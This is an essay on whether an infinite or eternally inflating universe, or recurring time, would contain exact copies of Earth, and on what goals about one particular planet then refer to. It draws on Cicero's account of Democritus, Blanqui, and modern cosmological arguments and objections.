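# Exact Copies of Earth in Infinite and Recurring Universes, and What Goals About One Planet Refer To

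## Exact copies and goals about one place

Some cosmologists hold that space is infinite and contains planets exactly like Earth, with people exactly like us on them, too far away for any telescope to see. If the matter in a region of a given size can have only a finite number of histories, and there are infinitely many such regions, then some histories must repeat, very probably including ours. Older traditions taught something similar about time, that the same events return age after age. Philosophers have taken up both ideas, partly because people care about particular things, such as a daughter or a planet, and exact copies would make it less obvious what that concern is about.

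Whether the copies exist is in dispute. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, derive them with probability 1 from quantum mechanics and the theory of inflation, according to which the early universe expanded extremely fast for a time. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, reply that the arguments for infinite repetition rest on doubtful assumptions and that the conclusion does not follow from current physics. Even before the dispute is settled, anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that the copies exist has reason to ask what their own goals would refer to if the copies do exist.

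### One planet, then many

An agent, which could be a person or an institution, might have the single goal of keeping this planet habitable. At first it believes the universe contains only one Earth. Then it studies cosmology and comes to think that there are infinitely many exact copies of this planet, each with an exact copy of the agent pursuing a goal stated in the same words.

If an agent believes there is only one Earth, "this planet" has one candidate. If it comes to believe there are infinitely many exact copies, the phrase has infinitely many candidates, at least if the agent identifies the planet by description: third from its star, one large moon, these coastlines, this many people with these names. The copies fit the description however detailed it is. The agent's goal may only ever have concerned the planet it is on, or it may have concerned any planet of this kind. While the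 agent knew of only one such planet, it had no reason to notice the difference or decide between the two.

The agent's *world model*, its account of what exists and how it behaves, has changed, but the planet itself has not. A sailor who has sworn to return to "the island with the two peaks" is in a comparable position when a better chart shows a dozen islands with two peaks.

The other half of the agent is its *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's goals. In this example, the rule gives 1 to every outcome in which this planet can still support human life a thousand years from now, and 0 to every other outcome. Suppose the agent can pay for either a store of seed against failed harvests or a defence against asteroids. It estimates that the store would raise the chance of the good outcome from 80 to 85 per cent and that the defence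 would raise it to 90, so it pays for the defence. This calculation is clear if there is only one Earth. If there are infinitely many copies, a single outcome contains infinitely many planets of this description, some habitable and some barren, and the agent needs to know which of them the rule is about before it can give the outcome a number. The rule might cover this planet alone, the sum over all the copies, the existence of at least one copy that does well, or the proportion of copies that do. Choosing among these may turn out to be easy, but the agent does not have to choose if there is only one Earth.

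Goals about a particular person, thing or place are *local goals*. Knobe and colleagues describe a father who sees his daughter crying and runs to comfort her. He wants her in particular to feel better, not just some girl like her. They also describe a donor who gives to the Audubon Society, an American bird charity, so that there will be more goldfinches in the world. Any goldfinch will do, so the donor's goal is not local. Copies raise a different problem for this goal, since it is hard to see how anyone can add to a number that is already infinite.

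### Being alike and being the same

Ordinary speech uses "the same" for two relations. Two coins fresh from one press are the same in that nobody could tell them apart. The coin that someone drops in the morning and finds again in the evening is the same in that there is only one coin. Philosophers call the relation between the two fresh coins *qualitative identity*, being exactly alike, and the relation between the lost coin and the found one *numerical identity*, being one and the same thing. A woman of seventy is numerically identical with the girl she once was, although they have hardly a visible feature in common, and the two fresh coins remain two however closely they match. (Under a microscope real coins always differ a little, which is why perfect likeness between separate large objects is so unfamiliar.)

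The thesis of Knobe and colleagues depends on distinguishing these relations. They claim that everything that could happen to a person will happen to someone exactly like that person, somewhere, not that it will all happen to that person. A type is a kind of thing and a token is a single instance of it, so the word "banana" contains one type of vowel and three tokens of it. In their terms, whatever can happen to a person of a given type happens to some token of that type.

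An *exact copy* is a separate thing that shares every qualitative feature of the original over a stated finite region and time. Location is not one of these features, since a copy of Earth in Earth's place would be Earth. The stated region matters because a planet could match ours from its core to the top of its atmosphere but have different stars overhead. Astronomers on the two planets would eventually write different catalogues, and the match would end. To make histories countable, the physicists who argue for copies divide a region into small cells and record, to a limited precision, what each cell contains at successive moments. They treat two regions with the same record, or *coarse-grained history*, as exact copies.

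A *near copy* matches the original only within some stated tolerance. Soler Gil and Alfonseca illustrate the idea with Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book of 1,312,000 characters. Each book has more than thirty million neighbours that differ from it by one character. The finite library contains each book only once, but if its shelves went on forever, it would contain each book infinitely many times. One would likewise expect near copies of Earth to be far more common than exact ones in any large volume of space. To compare whole histories, Soler Gil and Alfonseca represent a planet's past as a line through the space of all possible states, and call another planet's past "almost equal" if its line always stays within a fixed distance of the first. How wide to set the tolerance depends on what one cares about, since one misplaced grain of sand would matter to almost nobody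 but one altered virus might matter a great deal.

### Democritus and Blanqui

The idea of a second Earth is older than modern cosmology, though it was not common. Soler Gil and Alfonseca remark that people who believed in repetition usually thought it happened over time rather than elsewhere in space, because Earth did not look like one of many planets until modern astronomy. That seems right as a rule, but Democritus, the Greek atomist of the fifth century BC, is an exception if the reports of him are accurate.

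The reports come from Cicero's *Academic Questions*, a Roman dialogue about whether anything can be known. In it, the general Lucullus complains about the sceptics of Plato's Academy, who held that any mark of a true perception could also belong to a false one. Lucullus protests that the sceptics call on Democritus for support. Democritus taught that there are countless worlds, some of them exactly alike, down to the people in them. On this view, there are innumerable men exactly like Quintus Lutatius Catulus, who is present as Lucullus speaks. If atoms have formed a second Catulus in another world, the sceptics ask, why could they not form one in this world, which is surely big enough? Anyone who met the second man would take him for the first, and nothing in the experience would reveal the mistake.

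Lucullus answers that he does not accept Democritus's physics, and that everything has some property of its own. He then asks whether the Servilii, twins famous for their likeness, would have been the same man if they were as alike as people said. He adds that their family could tell them apart even if strangers could not, and that poultry keepers on Delos could look at an egg and name the hen that laid it. These last two examples do not answer Democritus, because his matching worlds by hypothesis have no differences for a practiced observer to find. His point about the twins still applies, because two men are not the same man however alike they are. Lucullus is applying the distinction between qualitative and numerical identity to copies of a whole world.

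Later in the same dialogue, also called *Academica*, Cicero speaks as himself (in Rackham's 1933 translation). He pretends to choose Democritus as his master and imagines Lucullus's side protesting. They ask whether he really believes that, while the friends sit at Bauli looking across to Puteoli, innumerable other groups with the same names, honours, minds and ages are discussing the same subjects in similar places. Neither passage is ideal evidence about Democritus, because Cicero wrote more than three centuries after him and both passages have the doctrine described by people who find it ridiculous. Neither passage explains why Democritus thought that worlds would match so exactly.

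The French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui worked out a reason to expect exact copies of Earth in *Eternity by the Stars* (1872), a short astronomy book he wrote in 1871 while imprisoned in a sea fort off Brittany. He starts from the analysis of starlight, which had recently shown that the sun and the stars contain the same chemical elements as Earth. Chemists knew of sixty-four elements, and he allows for a hundred. He argues that nature builds only one sort of large structure from them, a star with its planets, and that a limited stock of elements can yield only a limited number of different systems. He also takes space to be infinite and full of stars everywhere, so every design must repeat without end, including ours.

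Blanqui's argument has a gap, because a finite list of elements does not give a finite list of arrangements. In the physics of his day, two atoms could be any distance apart, and distance varies continuously. Knobe and colleagues concede that classical mechanics would leave infinitely many possibilities, and they appeal to quantum mechanics to close the gap. But Blanqui's 1872 argument already had the same basic form, with finitely many designs in an infinite space.

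Blanqui concluded that somewhere there is a complete duplicate of our globe, down to the grains of sand and the Emperor of Germany, where a man exactly like the reader sits in his slippers with a newspaper. He insisted that such duplicates are very rare, and that someone could search a telescope's whole field without finding one. He also asked how large a region has to match, and whether Earth could have an exact double without Jupiter having one too. He thought the suns would have to be identical but had too little data to say about the other planets. He did not think the answer mattered much, since solar systems that match throughout would repeat as well.

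### Copies that match until today

Hallward, in *Blanqui's bifurcations*, finds the book puzzling because Blanqui had spent his life convinced that a few determined activists can change the course of history, yet here he defends a universe of endless repetition. But Blanqui does leave the future open, since he says that even the perfect double of Earth, identical in every stone and incident, matches ours only up to today and diverges from tomorrow. On other globes, he writes, the English lost at Waterloo because Marshal Grouchy did not blunder, and a man who turned down a career here took it up there.

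He thought that the copies diverge because of human caprice, and that matter left to itself keeps to a fixed course. Knobe and colleagues attribute the divergence to chance. Their simplest example is a box containing one radioactive atom. Over a given period the atom may or may not decay and emit a particle, and quantum mechanics gives each history a probability without settling which will occur. On their account, the universe of 300 million years ago contained infinitely many planets exactly like Earth at that time. Some of these went on to have mammals, a smaller proportion had humans, and an almost unimaginably small proportion came to contain a person exactly like the one reading their paper.

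Suppose the agent who wants to keep this planet habitable has an exact copy on another planet, and the two planets match in every detail until noon today. Both agents start the same programme against a wheat disease. That night, a radioactive atom decays inside a fungal spore on one planet and damages the spore's DNA, producing a strain that the programme cannot contain. The corresponding atom on the other planet does not decay. After a thousand years the first planet is barren and the second is thriving. Each agent applies "this planet" to the one it stands on, so by their own rule the first outcome scores 0 and the second scores 1. Yet at noon neither agent could have found out by any inspection which planet it was on.

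So "exact copy" needs a time period. It is one claim that a planet is an exact copy of Earth up to noon today, and a different claim that it is a copy up to the end of the century or for its whole existence. Blanqui believed that all of these copies exist, including doubles that diverge from us tomorrow and doubles that never differ from us by even a thousandth of a second.

He also thought that the doubles should console us. On billions of earths, he wrote, we are at this moment in the company of people who are only a memory here, and the doubles who enjoy that company "are us, after all". This follows from his astronomy if he meant that the doubles are exactly like us, but not if he meant that they are numerically the same people as we are. Lucullus's answer about the twins is an objection to the second claim. But Blanqui acknowledged that many people, whom he considered small-minded, would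 rather have three or four more years in the present edition of the world than all the duplicates in infinity.

### Copies elsewhere and copies later

Blanqui argued that duplicates of Earth exist throughout both space and time. In his account, stars burn out, collide and form new systems from the debris, so other Earths exist now, others existed before ours, and others will exist after it. He says he had already written what he was writing in the fort and would write it for eternity, at a table, with a pen, in the same clothes. His book derives both kinds of repetition from one argument, but they are better treated separately when considering goals about one place.

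A copy elsewhere in space exists alongside the original. Blanqui jokes that it is a pity we cannot send our doubles advice that would spare them a good deal of folly. An agent has to ask which of the many existing planets its goal concerns, and whether anything it does could matter to planets it will never affect.

Suppose this planet becomes barren and, after an immense interval, a planet forms that is exactly like this one before it became barren, perhaps partly from the same atoms. An agent with a goal about this planet would want to know whether the later planet is a new one or the old one back again, and whether the agent's goal has been met late or has failed. Present events might also affect the later planet, whereas they could not affect a copy far away in space.

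The two pictures also differ in what they imply about a choice. If events recur exactly, as some Stoics taught and as characters in Nietzsche's books proclaim, the agent will repeat its choice infinitely many times, and what it rejects never happens. In the infinite space that Knobe and colleagues describe, infinitely many exact copies of the agent make the same choice, and infinitely many others, identical to it until that moment, choose what it rejected.

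## Why an infinite space would contain exact copies of Earth

The modern argument for exact copies has the same form as Blanqui's and rests on three premises. In a region of a given size, over a given stretch of time, only finitely many different histories can occur. There are infinitely many regions of that size. The regions develop independently, and each has some chance above zero of having the same history as ours. If all three are true, then with probability 1 infinitely many regions have had our history, and each contains an exact copy of Earth.

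The earliest version in modern cosmology lacked the premise about finitely many histories, and its conclusion was weaker.

### Similar histories

George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit published that version in 1979 as *Life in the Infinite Universe*. They assumed general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) and an infinite space that is the same everywhere on average, so that it contains infinitely many planets. Soler Gil and Alfonseca describe the rest of the argument. DNA-based life has a nonzero chance of arising on a planet, and a slightly different average temperature or density of matter would not reduce that chance to zero. Infinitely many planets therefore have such life. Because DNA molecules cannot be arbitrarily long, there are finitely many possible genomes, and each occurs infinitely many times.

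Two people can share a genome without sharing a history, though, as identical twins do. Coule, in *Is there paradox with infinite space?*, adds that different food and surroundings would make a distant genetic double behave differently. Later writers disagree about how much Ellis and Brundrit claimed. Soler Gil and Alfonseca credit them with planets identical to Earth, including their living things. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one* (2001), credit them only with regions whose histories are very similar to ours. Ellis himself, writing with Stoeger in *A note on infinities in eternal inflation* (2008), refers to identical civilizations with "semi-identical histories". The classical physics that Ellis and Brundrit used supports only the weaker claim, because it allows infinitely many arrangements of matter, however few genomes there are. Blanqui's argument has the same gap.

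Soler Gil and Alfonseca doubt that even very similar histories would recur in such a universe. Their first reason concerns a tube of fixed width around Earth's line in the space of all possible states. Another planet's line counts as "almost equal" if it stays inside this tube. The tube has a finite volume and the space has an infinite one, so they divide the first by the second and conclude that another planet's line has probability zero of staying inside. But this division treats all parts of an infinite space as equally likely, and no probability distribution can do that, because every finite part would get probability zero. Actual regions do not start out scattered evenly over all conceivable states. Their lines all begin close together because, as Garriga and Vilenkin point out, the early universe was nearly featureless, and one region was practically indistinguishable from another of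 the same size.

Their second reason is that the equations are chaotic, so two histories that begin close together separate. Over a finite time, however, the differences grow only by a finite factor, so a planet that starts close enough to Earth's state will still be close today. Soler Gil and Alfonseca reply that the uncertainty principle limits how close two starting points can be. If so, classical physics is the wrong theory for the question. In quantum mechanics the starting point does not determine the outcome, and we have to ask how many outcomes are possible.

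### Finitely many histories

Garriga and Vilenkin considered a region the size of the one we can now observe, over the period from recombination, when the universe first became transparent about 400,000 years after the big bang, to the present. They claimed that such a region has a finite number of possible histories, and therefore that some other regions have histories identical to ours, not just similar. They gave two main arguments for this.

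The first route divides the region into cells. Quantum uncertainty prevents any measurement, even in principle, from distinguishing states that are too close together. Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, gives the example of moving a chair by a centimetre, half a centimetre, a quarter and so on. This seems to give one room infinitely many possible states, but eventually the positions are too close to tell apart. To build a coarse-grained history, Garriga and Vilenkin therefore sort the possible values of each physical quantity into a limited number of bins, and list which bin holds its average value in each cell. Two cells and three bins give nine possible lists, and in general C cells and B bins give B^C, which is finite as long as C and B are.

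Interference limits how small the cells and bins can be. In quantum mechanics, two histories that are too similar both contribute to a single outcome, as the two paths of light do when they produce stripes on a screen, so it makes no sense to say that one happened and the other did not. When the interference between histories is negligible, physicists say that the histories *decohere*, and each has its own probability. Garriga and Vilenkin write the condition as |D(A,B)|^2 < ε |D(A,A) D(B,B)|. Here D(A,B) measures the interference between histories A and B, the other two terms give the weight of each history alone, and ε is a number much smaller than 1. In Knobe and colleagues' example of a radioactive atom in a box, the cells have to be larger than the quantum wavelength of the particle that the atom emits, or the histories of the particle's path will interfere.

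This argument also requires that the quantities stay within limits, since an unlimited range would need infinitely many bins. A region's finite energy would set those limits if there were no gravity, but gravitational energy can be negative, which allows matter to reach any density, as it does inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin put all densities above an extreme threshold, the Planck density, into one bin because, they argue, no human or similar observer could perceive differences among them.

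They also estimate the number of histories, N. The universe is about 10^61 Planck times old, where the Planck time, about 10^-44 seconds, is the natural unit of time in theories that combine gravity and quantum mechanics. Raising 10^61 to the fourth power, for three dimensions of space and one of time, gives about 10^244 cells of the smallest conceivable size. Larger cells would allow somewhat more bins in each, but the number of cells falls much faster than the number of bins rises, so the smallest cells give the highest count. The natural logarithm of N is therefore at most about 10^244. (The number of digits in N is a little less than half of ln N.) They regard this as a gross overestimate, because cells so small would not decohere. With cells the size of an atom, the exponent drops below 150. As a rough check, an atom is about 10^25 Planck lengths across, so the number of cells falls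 by a factor of about 10^99, to about 10^145, and multiplying by the logarithm of the number of bins raises this by a factor of less than 100.

The second argument uses entropy, which here measures how many distinguishable states a system can be in. Physicists have conjectured that a region's entropy is at most a quarter of the area of its boundary, measured in Planck units. The original bound fails in some cases, such as collapsing stars, but Garriga and Vilenkin assume only that some finite bound exists. If a region's entropy is finite, it has finitely many distinguishable states at any moment, and therefore finitely many histories over finitely many moments. Vilenkin puts the number of states of our observable region at about e^(10^122). With one reading at every Planck time since the big bang, ln N would be at most 10^61 × 10^122, or 10^183, well below the limit from cells and bins.

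Garriga and Vilenkin add that if minds work like discrete computers, with neurons that either fire or do not, the number of possible sequences of thoughts in a region is also finite. This result would be enough for anyone who cared only about experiences.

#### What "identical" means here

Two regions with the same coarse-grained history can still differ in finer detail. Coule objects that quantum mechanics has not made nature discrete. Without a limit on accuracy, he says, there would be as many possible football games as there are points in a continuous space, and the underlying quantities of quantum theory are still continuous. For example, a photon's polarisation can point in any direction, so it has a continuum of possible states, but any one polarisation measurement has only two possible outcomes. The entropy bound limits how many states a measurement could tell apart, not how many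 exist.

Coule is right about this, but it does not refute the premise. Two regions could have the same record in every cell and differ by a millionth of a degree in the polarisation of one photon. They would still be exact copies, because only the records have to match. The difference might slightly change the chances of later events, but Garriga and Vilenkin already expect regions with the same past to diverge by chance. A claim that copies match in every detail of their quantum states would need a stronger argument than theirs.

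#### Objections to the count

Soler Gil and Alfonseca deny that the number of histories is finite. They object that the calculation treats space as made of cells, although attempts to detect a quantum structure of space, for instance by timing light from distant cosmic explosions, have found nothing. But the calculation uses cells only to keep records and would work equally well in a continuous space. Their stronger objection is that the formalism of decoherent histories is controversial among specialists. Knobe and colleagues say that their picture does not depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. It does not require parallel quantum universes, but their count of histories does depend on the formalism.

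Soler Gil and Alfonseca also object to the treatment of gravity. They say that every history passed through the big bang, where the density may have been infinite, and that the solar system orbits a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, so no account of Earth's history can leave out such places. But Garriga and Vilenkin start the count at recombination, when conditions were mild, and anything earlier matters only through the traces it had left by then. The black hole's pull on the stars around it acts in cells of ordinary density, and only its interior goes into the single bin. If some future civilization drew energy from a black hole, as they imagine, the effects outside it would also count as part of the history.

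A final objection is that in an expanding universe the number of bins might grow with time, and histories might diverge without limit. The number of possible histories does grow with the length of time considered, but it remains finite for any finite time. The argument therefore implies that there are copies that match Earth up to any chosen date, but not that any of them will match forever.

Coule instead looks for more possibilities than there are quantum states. A cellular automaton is a grid of coloured cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. He considers rules that replace each block of n cells with another block. With k colours there are k^(n k^n) such rules. For blocks of 1,000 cells and ten colours this is 10^(10^1003), more than his figure of 10^(10^120) for the quantum states of the observable universe. He takes this to suggest that our lives, which involve many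 such games at once, will never repeat.

But writing out a typical rule of this kind would take about 10^1003 digits, and by Coule's own figure the visible universe can store only about 10^120 bits. Nearly all of the rules therefore define games that nobody in a region like ours could write down or play, so the number of rules does not increase the number of histories that can happen there.

He also suggests that there might be as many possibilities as there are whole numbers, and that in that case there would be no repeats. This is a mistake. Suppose that there were one possible history for each whole number, and that the first had probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Each history would still recur infinitely often among infinitely many independent regions, because it has a fixed probability above zero. Assuming a finite number of histories is a convenient way to ensure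 such probabilities, but the argument doesn't require it. The argument could fail if there were a continuum of possible histories, because each one could then have probability zero.

The mathematician Rudy Rucker thinks physicists assume away the possibility that matter is endlessly smooth or endlessly complex, with room for variety at every scale. In *Against Recurrence #1*, he says that Max Tegmark, one of the best-known defenders of the argument, slips in his conclusion as an observation when he describes a universe as a grid of slots, each filled with a particle or left empty. Nobody can rule out that matter might be endlessly varied. The count of possible arrangements would be wrong if a deeper theory replaced quantum mechanics and differences too fine for quantum mechanics to register affected what happens. But the limit on fine detail comes from the best-tested theory of matter, so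 for now the burden of proof lies with those who think it fails.

### Infinitely many regions

Ellis and Brundrit assumed that space is infinite, while Garriga and Vilenkin derive this from the theory of inflation. In this theory, space before our big bang was in a high-energy state called the false vacuum, whose gravity repels. Vilenkin says that in some models a patch of false vacuum doubles in size every 10^-37 seconds, and about 330 doublings enlarge it by a factor of 10^100. The false vacuum is unstable and decays into a hot fireball of particles and radiation, which we call the big bang.

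The false vacuum decays by chance, at different times in different places. Suppose that during some short interval half of it decays while the rest doubles in width, and so grows eightfold in volume. There is then four times as much false vacuum as before. As this repeats, the false vacuum keeps growing, so inflation stops in some places but never everywhere, which is why physicists call it *eternal inflation*. Each place where it stops becomes what Knobe and colleagues call an island universe, and ours is one of them.

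An island universe that begins small can still be infinite, because its size at a given moment depends on the clock used. Suppose that the island is a bubble whose wall moves outward at nearly the speed of light. By a clock that covers the whole universe, the bubble is finite at every moment. For people inside, a more natural clock is the density of matter, which falls as each place expands and cools after its own big bang. By the outside clock, places nearer the wall had their big bang later, so they also reach the present density here later. Since the bubble grows forever, there is no last place to reach it. All the places with this density share one moment by the inside clock, and together they form an infinite space. Relativity allows both clocks, and as Vilenkin notes, the question whether our duplicates are living right now has no definite answer.

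Ellis and Stoeger think the infinity appears only because of an idealization. The usual calculation assumes that the bubble starts at a single point, O. In the simplest case, a flat spacetime without gravity, one can draw an infinite surface containing every event at a given elapsed time from O, so an infinite space seems to appear the moment the bubble forms. But a real quantum event occupies a region with some width ε, however small. The elapsed time to events on the surface is not constant when measured from a point P at distance ε from O. For distant events its square is approximately 2εT, where T is the time of the event by the outside clock, and this grows without limit. A process that depends on the whole starting region therefore takes longer and longer to reach places further out, and it never reaches all of them. Ellis and Stoeger conclude that the universe approaches an infinite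 number of galaxies or civilizations but never attains it.

Their calculation shows that the infinite surface is not a single moment for everything in the starting region. Whether there are infinitely many regions then depends on whether the future already exists. Ellis and Stoeger hold that spacetime comes into being as events happen, so at any time there are only finitely many regions, and there may not yet be a single copy of Earth. Someone who thinks that past, present and future are equally real can accept the whole calculation and still count infinitely many regions in spacetime. The disagreement matters for an agent with a goal about this planet, because on the first view most or all of the copies are in the future.

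Coule objects that inflation has had only a finite time to produce regions, because Vilenkin, with Arvind Borde and Alan Guth, proved that it cannot extend forever into the past. He infers that if inflation started from a finite space, it has produced only finitely many regions. But the theorem does not rule out inflation continuing forever into the future, so his objection reduces to Ellis and Stoeger's. He also lists physical reasons why inflation might not be eternal. For example, quantum fluctuations of matter might not carry over to the geometry of space in the way the theory requires.

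Inflation predicted that space would look flat on the largest observable scales and that the early universe would have a particular pattern of small variations in density, and observation has confirmed both. Knobe and colleagues argue that a theory tested in the region we can see gives us reason to believe its predictions about regions we cannot see. This seems right, but these tests concern how inflation ended in our region, and a theory in which inflation ended everywhere, and so was not eternal, could pass them too. Vilenkin answers that inflation is eternal in practically all the models proposed so far.

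### Measuring the shape of space

Space could also be infinite without eternal inflation. If matter is spread evenly on large scales, general relativity allows three kinds of geometry. A *closed* space is finite and curves back on itself, like the surface of a ball but with three dimensions instead of two. A *flat* space follows the geometry taught in school, and an *open* space curves the opposite way from a closed one. In their simplest forms, flat and open spaces are infinite. Cosmologists describe the curvature with a number, Ω_K, that is negative for a closed space, zero for a flat one and positive for an open one.

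Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that the inference from geometry to infinity also requires space beyond our view to resemble the space within it. There is good evidence that matter is spread evenly through the space we can observe. Tegmark (2003) reports in *Parallel Universes* that the mass inside a sphere 10^25 metres in radius varies by only about 1 per cent from place to place, and that at the edge of the observable universe the variation is about one part in 100,000. As he argues, this is strong evidence that galaxies continue far beyond what we can see, but it does not show that they continue forever.

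Recent measurements of the curvature of space are close to zero but differ in sign. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), an analysis of data from the South Pole Telescope and other instruments, gives Ω_K = −0.0085 ± 0.0048 from the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) alone. Adding distances from DESI, a galaxy survey, changes the value to +0.0027 ± 0.0012, about 2.5 standard deviations on the open side of flat. *It's All Ok* (2025) describes a similar hint from DESI as an open space with a radius of curvature of about 21 Hubble lengths (a Hubble length is roughly 14 billion light years). In *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025), the combined data are between 1.9 and 2.4 standard deviations from flat. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the difference is about 2.4 standard deviations, but it falls below 2 with a different statistical treatment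 of the background radiation.

Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, did not use the background radiation. They compared relative distances to exploding stars with the expansion rate at different times and obtained values of Ω_K between 0.22 and 0.33, again about two standard deviations from flat, towards an open universe. These values have the same sign as the one from DESI and the background radiation but are around a hundred times larger. When they removed the nearer stars, the preference for an open universe weakened, and for one sample of stars the sign changed. They describe their evidence as inconclusive.

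Even a precise measurement of curvature could not show that space is infinite. Every measurement has a margin of error, and if the true value of the curvature parameter is zero, that margin will always include slightly negative values, for which space is closed and finite. A firm positive value would exclude a closed space only if the curvature were the same everywhere, and nobody can check this beyond the observable region. Curvature also does not determine the overall shape of space, or its *topology*. A flat sheet of paper can be rolled into a cylinder without stretching, and a flat space can join up with itself in a similar way and be finite, so that a traveller who kept straight on would arrive back at the start.

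If space is finite and small enough, observations could reveal it. Light from one place would reach us from two directions, and the map of the background radiation would contain pairs of circles with matching patterns of warm and cool spots. According to *Limited Impact of CMB B-mode Polarization on Constraints on Cosmic Topology* (2026), searches with the WMAP and Planck satellites found no significant pairs, which puts a lower bound on the size of space. Statistical correlations in the radiation might still reveal a finite space that is somewhat too large for the circles to appear. No search can establish that space is infinite, because a finite space could be too large to detect.

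Failing to detect closure is also weak support for copies, because copies need an enormous space. If Ω_K were −0.0085, as the background radiation alone suggests, a simple closed space would have a radius of about 11 Hubble lengths and hold only about two hundred regions the size of ours. Each region has at least e^(10^122) possible states, so we should not expect a match among two hundred.

### A row of coins

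If there are infinitely many regions and only finitely many possible histories, at least one history must repeat, but it need not be ours. An infinite row of fair coins illustrates what else is needed for ours to repeat.

If the row is divided into blocks of 20 coins, the chance that a given block matches any particular pattern of 20 heads and tails is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the pattern turns up on average once in that many blocks. The chance that it is missing from all of the first n blocks is (1 − 1/1,048,576)^n. After 1,048,576 blocks this is about 37 per cent, so there is a 63 per cent chance that the pattern has appeared. (Rucker gives the same 63 per cent for the chance of finding a match to our region after searching as many regions as there are possibilities.) After ten times as many blocks the chance of a miss is less than one in 20,000, and after 100 million blocks it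 is less than one in 10^41. The chance of a miss approaches zero as the number of blocks grows, so with probability 1 the pattern appears somewhere. The row after that point is still infinite, so with probability 1 the pattern appears again, and so on without end.

The same reasoning holds for patterns longer than 20 coins and for coins that rarely land heads, though the first match will probably be farther along the row. In the argument about copies, each block is a region of space and the pattern is the history of our region. That history is immensely long, but it still recurs because the row is endless.

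The coins must be independent, and the chance of a match must not shrink too quickly along the row. If the chance at the nth block were 1/n^2, the chances over the whole row would add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 the pattern would appear only finitely many times. Something similar would happen in the universe if all matter lay in one island surrounded by endless empty space. Tegmark thinks the evidence that matter is spread evenly has refuted this old picture.

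Without randomness, an infinite space might not contain a copy of Earth. Similarly, a row of coins that alternates heads and tails forever never contains two heads together. Rucker gives the example of the infinite set {2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, ...}, which contains every even number from 2 upwards but only one odd number. Vilenkin says that an infinite space could contain one galaxy repeated endlessly and nothing else, and that the argument therefore requires a "randomizer" to pick the starting state of each region.

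In Garriga and Vilenkin's argument, quantum chance during inflation gave each region slightly different initial variations in density. Neighbouring regions share some of the largest variations, so they are not fully independent, but the argument needs only regions that lie far apart. Quantum mechanics gives a probability above zero to every history that breaks no exact law, such as the conservation of energy or electric charge. Garriga and Vilenkin conclude that all such histories happen, including ones in which Al Gore is President and Elvis is still alive.

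Sangalli (2016), in *Gambling on the existence of other universes*, rejects the step from probability to existence. He suspects that Tegmark relies on a theorem of Émile Borel, which states that if the chances of success in an endless series of independent trials add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many trials succeed. Borel himself warned that such results apply only in mathematics, where one can imagine repeating an experiment forever. Sangalli's example is an endless sequence of random letters, which by the theorem contains the works of Shakespeare infinitely many times with probability 1. He doubts that any real device generates letters that are random in the theorem's sense, and he denies that an event with probability 1 must happen.

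Knobe and colleagues concede that an infinite universe could contain only finitely many copies of our region, but they disregard this possibility because they say its probability is strictly zero. An outcome with probability zero can still occur, since any particular endless sequence of coin tosses has probability zero and one of them occurs. But a finite number of trials is enough to be convincing. After 100 million blocks, the odds against the 20-coin pattern being missing are more than 10^41 to one, and we accept inferences of that kind about dice and gases without hesitation.

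Sangalli's doubt about the randomness is harder to answer because it concerns a fact about the universe, and we have observed only one region. Tegmark relies on measurements in which the early variations in density look like a standard random pattern. Sangalli asks what evidence there is that such a pattern would produce every possible universe. This objection is stronger against the claim that everything possible happens than against the claim that there are copies of Earth, because a copy only needs variations like those in our own region to occur again in the same combination. It is still unproved that the variations in distant regions arose independently and from the same range as ours.

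#### When the possibilities form a continuum

A continuum of possible histories threatens the argument because any exact history could then have probability zero, even if there are infinitely many regions. Imagine an endless row of spinners instead of coins, each of which stops at some exact angle. The chance of a spinner stopping at any given angle is zero, and with probability 1 no two spinners in the row stop at exactly the same angle. The angles that do come up can be put in a numbered list, first spinner, second spinner and so on, but a further spin has probability zero of hitting any angle on that list.

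If histories varied continuously, as angles do, then infinitely many regions would realize almost none of the possible histories, and ours would almost certainly happen only once. Soler Gil and Alfonseca make this objection to Ellis and Brundrit. There are at most as many planets as whole numbers, and in classical physics there are far more possible histories than that, so each inhabited planet could have its own. A spinner always stops at an angle whose probability was zero, so Tegmark's defenders would be wrong to argue that our history must have had a probability above zero because it happened.

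If nature is continuous in a way that affects what happens, there are no exact copies of Earth, but under the other premises there are infinitely many planets as close to Earth as anyone cares to specify. Ellis and Brundrit's physics supports this conclusion. The chance that a spinner stops within a thousandth of a degree of a chosen angle is 1 in 180,000, so in an infinite collection of spinners, infinitely many do. The same holds for any other width above zero. Garriga and Vilenkin conclude that there are exact copies because their bins also have widths, which they take from quantum mechanics rather than choose for convenience.

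### How far away the copies would be

Tegmark estimated that the nearest exact copy of you should be within about 10^(10^29) metres. Within about 10^(10^91) metres there should be a sphere 100 light years in radius that is identical to the one centred here. He says its inhabitants will have the same perceptions as us for the next century, since nothing from outside the sphere can reach its centre sooner. The two spheres will diverge earlier if quantum chance plays out differently in them. Within about 10^(10^115) metres there should be an entire observable region identical to ours.

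He obtained the last of these figures by counting the possible arrangements of protons. At temperatures below 100 million degrees, the observable region has room for about 10^115 protons. Each place either contains a proton or does not, so there are 2^(10^115) arrangements, and one expects to search about that many regions before finding a match. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the distance to the match is the cube root of the number of regions. Tegmark calls this an extremely conservative estimate. He expects the nearest copy of you to be much closer than 10^(10^29) metres, because planets form and life evolves by the same processes everywhere, and these make people far more likely than a random arrangement of particles would. He thinks our own observable region probably has at least 10^20 habitable planets.

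The figures are based on the number of possible arrangements at a single moment. Garriga and Vilenkin count whole histories, which outnumber arrangements, so a region that matched ours in every event since recombination would on average be further away. An arrangement could also match ours without sharing our past if its particles came together by chance, which becomes important for copies in the far future.

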